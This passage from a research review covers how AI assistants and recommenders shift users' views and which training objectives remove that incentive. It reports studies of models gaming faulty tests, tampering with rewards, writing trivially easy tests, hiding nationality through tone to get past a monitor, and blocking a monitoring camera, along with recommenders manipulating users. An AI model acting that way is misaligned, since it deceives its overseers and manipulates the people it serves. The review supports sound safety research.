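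In the 28-day trial, preference for AI rose only when people could discuss personal matters, so daily use alone doesn't explain the rise. The three groups started at different levels of preference, but the result held after adjustment for this. A greater concern is that the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The trial also measured only people's stated preferences, not whom they later turned to.

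### Writing assistants with an opinion

An assistant can also change people's views while helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two groups got suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side, while a control group wrote without help.

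In a survey after the task, 45% of people with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favorable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

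The researchers didn't ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because people who have stated a view may feel committed to it. Afterwards they asked what participants had thought before the task, but the assistant seems to have shifted those answers too. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups valid, but the study can't show which individuals changed their minds. The survey also came too soon after the task to show whether the change lasted.

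Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues repeated the test with 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments, published in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' views again moved toward the position in the assistant's suggestions. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments, so the act of writing may be part of the cause.

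The slant in these experiments was deliberate. In the 2023 study, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side. The effect of ordinary assistants depends on how slanted they are without instructions to take a side. Researchers can measure this with *IssueBench* (2025), a set of about 2.5 million writing requests on 212 political issues.

### Loops within a single deployment

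An AI agent can create a feedback loop from the results of its own actions. Suppose an agent writes a shop's newsletter and is told to get more customers to open it. An alarming subject line does well, so the agent writes a more alarming one the next week, and keeps escalating until customers complain. This can happen without any change to the model itself, because the results of the agent's earlier choices become part of its input.

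Pan and colleagues studied these loops in 2024 under the name "in-context reward hacking". *COBALT* (2026) uses the term for a model that exploits vague or faulty feedback during use and drifts away from the behavior it learned in training. In its experiments, models received feedback from incorrect tests of their code, and even recent models often changed their code to match the tests' errors. The models couldn't alter the tests, so they exploited bad feedback without influencing its source.

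Memory can make such behavior persist. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models that had found a hidden solution in one word game almost always used it again in later games. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) reports that earlier exchanges can also lead an assistant to resist a user's new instruction or alter the work it delivers. A log of users' instructions would not show this, because only the assistant's response changes.

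### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a loop that runs through many users. A language model learns beliefs from people, repeats them to people, and later learns them again. They hypothesize that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change with new evidence.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each user makes a new, noisy measurement and combines all their measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines the users' estimates. Both the users and the AI give more weight to estimates with higher confidence, defined as precision (the reciprocal of the variance).

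The AI multiplies each user's stated confidence by λ₁, its trust in users, and each user multiplies the AI's by λ₂. Users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. If every user starts with one unit of confidence, the AI receives (N − 1)λ₁ units, and each user gets back

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is greater than 1, old evidence gains weight each time it goes around the loop. With 100 users and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so one unit of evidence counts as 64 after three trips. New measurements add only a little at each step and soon stop mattering. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the true value if the product is greater than 1, but does if it is 1 or less.

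The proof doesn't show that the final error will be large, because the random errors of 100 users partly cancel out and the group in this model could lock in a number close to the truth. The threshold also depends on how trust changes with the number of users. If the AI's trust in each of the 100 users were only 0.01, the loop would amplify old evidence only if users trusted the AI more than themselves (λ₂ greater than 1). The researchers acknowledge that people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group.

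They also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, using opinions from Reddit on four topics. The simulated people consulted an "authority" whose views came from their statements. On every topic, their opinions converged near one extreme. The model's tendencies may have contributed, since it played both the people and the authority.

Models might be able to avoid some of the double counting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models trained to give less weight to reports that only repeat earlier information. In simulated loops where people repeated an AI's claims without adding evidence, this training reduced drift and related errors by 65 to 77% for Qwen models and 79 to 91% for Phi models.

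### Evidence from chat logs

Qiu and colleagues looked for lock-in among real people in WildChat, a year of logs from a website that gave access to ChatGPT models. The logs contain 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users. They measured the diversity of ideas in users' messages on a scale from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated). In their main analysis, which covered ideas about morality, politics and religion, diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

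They then examined the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Suppose diversity had been falling by 0.001 a week and began to fall by 0.003 a week on the day of a switch (invented figures). Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend would suggest that the switch caused it. The researchers found a downward bend at all three switches they could examine. They also estimated the effect of new versions among the most active 1% of users, controlling for other differences. The estimate was negative for all six measures of diversity, but statistically significant for only two.

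Even if the switches caused the bends, they may not have done so through a loop of beliefs. A new version might refuse more political questions or attract people with different interests, and either could narrow the range of messages. Everyone on the site got the new version at the same time, so there was no comparison group still using the old one in the same weeks. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity dropped and suggest randomized experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

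The same problem affects a trend reported in *Who's in Charge?*, which found that Claude conversations with the potential for such harm became more common over time. Claude may have changed its users, but different people may also have started using it, or the same people may have begun to discuss more personal problems.

### Designing a better measurement

Most of the randomized trials measured attitudes, not the instructions people gave. To measure influence on instructions, researchers could ask participants to write down their goals and first few requests before they see any output. Writing these down might commit people to their first ideas, so researchers could ask only a random half to do it and compare the two halves.

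Recording a person's answer before they see the AI's lets researchers tell a changed judgment from one that already matched the AI's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They did so in 32.7% of cases when the AI disagreed with them, and in 0.3% when it agreed.

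Every group should get the same explanation of how the researchers will use its instructions. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment in which people who believed they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers of money, at their own expense, and kept doing so afterwards.

Researchers would then randomly assign participants to versions of the assistant that differ in one respect, such as whether it offers a next step. Another group would do the same tasks without an assistant, to show the effect of using one at all.

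An average change can hide large differences between people. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyzes 7,200 trials with 240 participants and finds that people's reported beliefs often didn't change. An average shift of 0.37 points on a seven-point scale could mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that one person in eight shifted by three points while the rest didn't change. Researchers should therefore report how many people changed their requests as well as how much.

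Some weeks after access ends, participants should write instructions for similar tasks without the assistant's help, perhaps addressed to a human colleague. The delay matters because a preference stated right after the last conversation may fade within days. This step would serve the same purpose as the post-period in experiments on recommender systems.

People may change their instructions because they have found a better way to get what they already wanted, so researchers also have to separate steering from learning. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) isolated this kind of learning by giving people a fixed goal. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator, and randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3.

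In an experiment where people wrote descriptions for an image model to copy a given picture, those using DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than those using DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 descriptions through DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people adapting their descriptions to the newer model. The task was fixed, so these changes in instructions didn't reflect a change in goals. In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote people's descriptions without their knowledge, which erased 58% of the improvement. Logs should therefore include both what the user typed and what the model received.

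Outside such experiments, people's goals can change too. Researchers could test for steering by randomly varying what an assistant suggests. Suppose a group of bakery owners all have the same sales records, and the assistant offers to draft a discount for half of them and to plan longer opening hours for the other half. If each half mostly requests what the assistant offered, the offers are steering them. If both halves mostly choose the option that best suits the goals they wrote down earlier, learning is the better explanation. The researchers could then show the owners the full records, including the week of roadworks, and ask whether they still want what they requested.

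## Training objectives that remove or limit the incentive

Suppose Alice asked her AI assistant to help her eat healthily, and she is now happy to order fast food. Before training such an assistant, developers have to decide which of her preferences to judge its actions by. They could use the preferences she had at the start, the ones she has at each moment, or the ones she ends up with. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight possible answers, and most practical methods for limiting influence resemble one of them.

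### Eight objectives

Let r(θ, t) be the score that a person in state θ would give to what the system does at step t. The person starts in state θ_0, is in θ_t at step t, and ends in θ_H. All sums below are expected values.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Whose preferences count |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ_t r(θ_t, t) | The person's at each moment |
| Final | Σ_t r(θ_H, t) | The person's at the end |
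| Initial | Σ_t r(θ_0, t) | The person's at the start |
| Natural-shift | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under inaction) × r(θ, t) | Those the person would have had without the system |
| Constrained real-time | Σ_t r(θ_t, t), using only policies that don't influence the person | The person's at each moment |
| Myopic | r(θ_t, t) for the current step only | The person's now |
| Privileged | Σ_t r(θ*, t) | Those of one state, θ*, that the developers choose |
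| Unambiguous desirability | No single sum, but Σ_t r(θ, t) must be at least as high as under inaction for every θ | Those of every state the person could reach |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize long-term clicks roughly follow the real-time objective, which turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. This objective can favor a change that the person opposes both before and after it happens. In one of the paper's examples, a person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so they prefer inaction by five points in both states. But over three steps, constant inaction totals 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by moving the person into a state where they score both options higher.

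Standard RLHF resembles the final objective, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. The final objective ignores the original self. In Bob's case, even a system that plans only one step ahead has an incentive to influence him, since influenced Bob would score that step at 100 and natural Bob would score inaction at 10. RLHF also resembles the myopic objective, because it usually scores each answer separately. Which comparison fits better depends on what counts as a step.

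### Judging by initial preferences

An objective that uses only a person's initial preferences can still give an AI system a reason to change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10.

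An assistant that follows the initial objective keeps encouraging Derek to write, because the ambitious Derek of the first day approves of every step. The objective ignores his later misery, so the assistant would act the same way however miserable he became. The assistant also changes Derek's preferences, even though the objective doesn't reward the change, because living the life he originally wanted makes him stop wanting it.

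In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, a situation he scores at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If an AI system makes him anxious about dehydration, he aims for three units and drinks two. This outcome scores 0 under his initial preferences, because two units was his goal, but −5 under his new preferences, because he still misses his target and now worries about dehydration.

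Initial preferences may also be the wrong ones to preserve. Suppose developers learn a therapy client's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on those preferences may keep encouraging the patterns after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Collecting his preferences again later may not help, because the chatbot may have kept them from changing.

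The natural-shift objective accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. If a woman's interest in crime stories would have risen from 20 to 30 without a news site, the objective uses 30 to score the site's choices in June. But it does not reward helping people improve beyond how they would have changed on their own. It also still rewards the assistant for pushing Derek into poetry, because he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant.

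The next table compares the objectives on four examples, including Bob and Derek. In the third, a news site can show a reader ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait scores higher at first but leaves the reader disillusioned with the site. In the fourth, Diana's AI trainer can nudge her to work out when she is tired. Everyone starts in their original state, and every objective except the myopic one is optimized over several steps.

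| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Shows conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news until the last step, then clickbait | Nudges her |
| Final | Shows conspiracy theories | Encourages poetry until the last step | Ordinary news | Nudges her |
| Initial, natural-shift, myopic, or privileged with the original self as judge | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
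| Constrained real-time or unambiguous desirability | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news | Leaves her alone |

The final objective stops encouraging Derek at the last step because his ambition then returns, which makes him approve of all the poetry he wrote. The objectives in the last row avoid conspiracy theories, unhappy poetry and clickbait only because they always choose inaction, which in the example includes ordinary news. Inaction also leaves Diana on the couch.

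### Planning further ahead or less far

A system's horizon, the number of steps it plans over, also affects whether it benefits from influence. With Bob, the system benefits only if its horizon is at least three steps, because the gains at later steps have to make up for the loss at the first.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible states, where the system can irreversibly move the person from one to the other. If the average score per step after the change can exceed the best average without it, the real-time objective favors the change whenever the horizon is long enough, no matter how much the change lowers the score at first.

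Shortening the horizon can create a different problem. A news site that plans only one step ahead picks clickbait, because it scores higher now and the loss of trust comes later, but a site that always plans at least two steps ahead picks ordinary news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

Influence can also score higher than inaction only at intermediate planning horizons. In a constructed example, inaction scores 1 at every step. Influence scores −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9 at the third, and one less at each step after that. A system that plans over six to fifteen steps influences the person, while one with a shorter or longer horizon leaves them alone. A developer who tested horizons of five and twenty steps would find no influence at either.

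It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube chose videos one at a time, but it chose each one by predicting how long the user would watch over the whole session. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly deploys such a recommender, measures session lengths and retrains it, the process converges on the same policy as reinforcement learning over the full session, provided the predictions are accurate enough. They add that real recommenders are more complicated than this idealized version.

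### Keeping today's reward function

One practical method scores future outcomes with the reward function the system has now, even if that function will later change. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimization. In their grid world, a standard agent tampers with its mistaken reward function to earn points for both rocks and diamonds. The function it has before tampering gives 1 point for a rock and −1 for a diamond, so current-RF optimization scores tampering and then collecting both at 1 − 1 = 0 points per step. Collecting only the rock scores 1, so the agent no longer has an incentive to tamper.

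The method cuts the path from the agent's action through the next reward function to the reward. The path through the positions of the rocks and diamonds remains, so the agent can still do its task. But the method protects the wrong reward function from tampering, and the agent has no reason to visit the user who would correct it. An agent that foresaw the effect of a correction might avoid the user because, judged by its current reward function, it would waste time on diamonds after being corrected. The version that Carroll, Foote and colleagues discuss does not have this problem because it makes a new plan at every step, as if its current reward function were permanent.

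Such replanning makes the method more responsive to people who change, but it doesn't solve Derek's problem. While he is ambitious, the assistant encourages him to write. When he becomes an unhappy poet, it stops, his ambition returns, and the cycle repeats.

A recommender can learn a model of a user's preferences, freeze it, and take its rewards from the frozen model. The recommender then gets no reward for changing the user's preferences, but its recommendations become outdated unless the developers update the model. An updated model will include the effects of any accidental influence the recommender has had on the user.

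### Ignoring one path to the reward

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* generalizes this approach. Developers first identify the "delicate" part of the world, for which it is hard to write a good reward and which deliberate action could easily harm. A user's political opinions are an example. Training then scores each action a by

U(a, Z as it would be after a default action)

where U is the total reward and Z is the delicate part. The action can earn reward in every way except by changing Z.

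In the earlier example, an ordinary recommender shows political posts because they anger the user, which leads to more clicks. If the default is the calm mood that apolitical posts would produce, political posts score 30% and apolitical posts score 40%, so the recommender shows apolitical ones. The actual click rate falls from 60% to 40% because the recommender no longer exploits the user's anger.

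The paper suggests three ways to choose the default. Developers can simulate how Z would develop under a policy they trust, use a simple rule for how Z usually changes, or hold Z at its current value. The first resembles the natural-shift objective and the third the initial one. Beyond a single step, developers need a simulator or extra assumptions because experiments alone generally can't reveal the necessary scores. Computing those scores would require knowing what a user would click on after seeing one set of posts while holding the opinions that another set would have produced.

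In a small test, an agent tried to reach an ice cream before it melted. The long path earned 1 point. The short path earned 10, but a person was blocking it, and the agent could push them into a river. A standard agent pushed the person and collected 10. When the researchers treated the person's position as delicate and held it at its current value, the agent took the long path. When they also made 10% of its actions random, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the now-clear short path. The method stops the agent from pushing someone in order to get through, but doesn't make it take special care to avoid accidents.

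The paper also applies the method to Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. It treats readers' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty to the site. Each round of selection scored the recommenders on how well they would have done if readers' interests had followed the default. All three defaults reduced the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

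The simulated readers' interests still drifted under every method, and even under random recommendations, because these readers become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows them the same topics more often, so it causes more drift whether or not it has an incentive to.

### Asking about a different action

Uesato and colleagues' decoupled approval also breaks the link between influence and reward, but without freezing preferences. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, takes one, and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training uses only that rating. The ratings are meant to reflect an action's long-term consequences, so the agent maximizes them one step at a time.

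Suppose a chatbot can either give frank advice, which the user would truly rate 5, or flatter, which the user would truly rate 3. Flattery also adds 10 points to whatever rating the user gives next. If the user rates the answer they just received, flattery gets 13 and frank advice gets 5. Now suppose the chatbot flatters half the time and asks the user to rate an answer chosen independently of the one it just gave. Flattery then adds an average of 5 points to both ratings, so frank advice averages 10 and flattery averages 8, which restores the true difference of two points.

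The proof of this result assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally, so it fails if flattery makes users approve of flattery in particular. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings, although they think a weaker one might be enough.

In a simulated world of apples and movable blocks, the decoupled agents tampered far less often than standard ones. Much of the improvement came from learning one step at a time from approval, since agents that did so without decoupling also tampered much less. Those agents threw or carried blocks they came across on the way to the apples, but didn't go looking for blocks. Decoupling removed the reward for this opportunistic tampering too.

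The two decoupled agents' true returns were 7% and 20% below those of an agent that couldn't tamper with its rewards. But the supervisor in this experiment was a neural network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to predict the consequences of actions that the agent didn't take, and would sometimes be wrong.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Google DeepMind's MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, also replaces future rewards with a supervisor's judgment. At each step, the system maximizes

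immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Rewards from later steps don't count. Alice's assistant, for example, would get credit for a reply that the overseer expected to improve her health. It would get no credit for soothing her worries so that she gave higher ratings next month.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two tasks with two steps each. They gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards, so only the horizon differed. In the first task, the model wrote a program and the tests it had to pass. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, and its programs did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the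 model to act as a bad programmer, which makes the setup less like normal training.

In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses, the summary presented her very low debt-to-income ratio as a strength. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it presented her very small disposable income as a weakness. Changing the nationality on an application greatly reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained model but did not affect the model trained with MONA, which scored about as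 well as possible without using nationality.

These tasks show that removing rewards from later steps can stop a language model from setting up its own later success. Changing a user now to get better ratings later has the same structure, but the tasks involved no users whose preferences could change.

The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because this influenced the frozen copy's decision. Overseers could likewise reintroduce a chatbot's incentive to influence users if they approved its replies after seeing what users did next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want overseers to predict consequences without observing them.

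This advice conflicts with a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of an answer's consequences. Raters who see the consequences are harder to fool with a pleasant but bad answer. But a system scored on consequences can also raise its score by shaping them. MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, because a single flattering answer can win approval immediately.

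MONA also keeps an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In a small grid world, the agent needed a longer horizon to do its task well when approval was less accurate, and longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera that monitored it. In January 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring first.

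### Removing the incentive or penalizing the influence

All these methods change what the system gains from influencing people. A developer could instead measure the influence and subtract it from the reward, as the preference-shift penalty for recommenders does. A penalty can discourage accidental influence, such as the drift that path-specific training left in place on the simulated news site. But it applies only to influence that the measure detects, and training can teach the system to evade the measure.

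This happened with the tampering detector in the simulated apple-collecting world. But Uesato and colleagues also added the detector to the agent whose rewards were out of reach. That agent had only disturbed the blocks by accident, and the penalty reduced the share of episodes in which it did so from 6% to 2%, while its return fell only from 14.8 to 14.4. The penalty worked when the agent had nothing to gain by evading it. This is a good reason to remove the incentive first and then penalize any remaining influence, although the evidence comes from one simulated task.

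Developers can also keep a detector out of training and use it only as a check before release, so that training doesn't teach the system to evade it. The agreement penalty for sycophancy also relies on a detector, so developers face the same choice about whether to use that detector in training.

In the loan experiment, a monitor penalized any mention of nationality but missed that the model conveyed it through tone. The model probably didn't learn to do this to evade the penalty. When the researchers reversed the penalty's sign by mistake and rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still conveyed it only through tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

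### Allowing useful influence

The constrained real-time objective requires people to develop exactly as they would have without the system, so a tutoring system could not teach students anything that changes how they judge its lessons. Methods that remove the incentive to influence people are less strict because they let the tutor change students as a side effect. But if students' understanding counts as delicate, the tutor is not rewarded for improving it.

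Unambiguous desirability is Carroll, Foote and colleagues' attempt to allow such influence without first defining which influence is legitimate. A policy passes if

total score by θ under the policy ≥ total score by θ under inaction

for every state θ that the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any of these selves without making another worse off.

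The rule works in a case where Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI system can persuade Taylor to choose either career, or it can do nothing. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the undecided Taylor all think that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore allows the system to encourage either choice.

In the Bob and Diana examples, the only acceptable choice for the system is to do nothing. Diana objects to the nudges when she is tired, and that objection blocks them even if she would be grateful afterwards. A student who hates practicing could likewise block a music tutor. The more a person's possible selves disagree, the less a system may do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that developers who find no acceptable action should reconsider whether to build the system. Kanwal and Tran's human-tutor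 baseline would allow a system to do more.

Agreement among all the selves doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the water example, the rule allows the system to make Charlie anxious, because each of his possible selves scores this higher than inaction. Yet he would be better off if the system left him alone, judging by the scores he would give at each moment.
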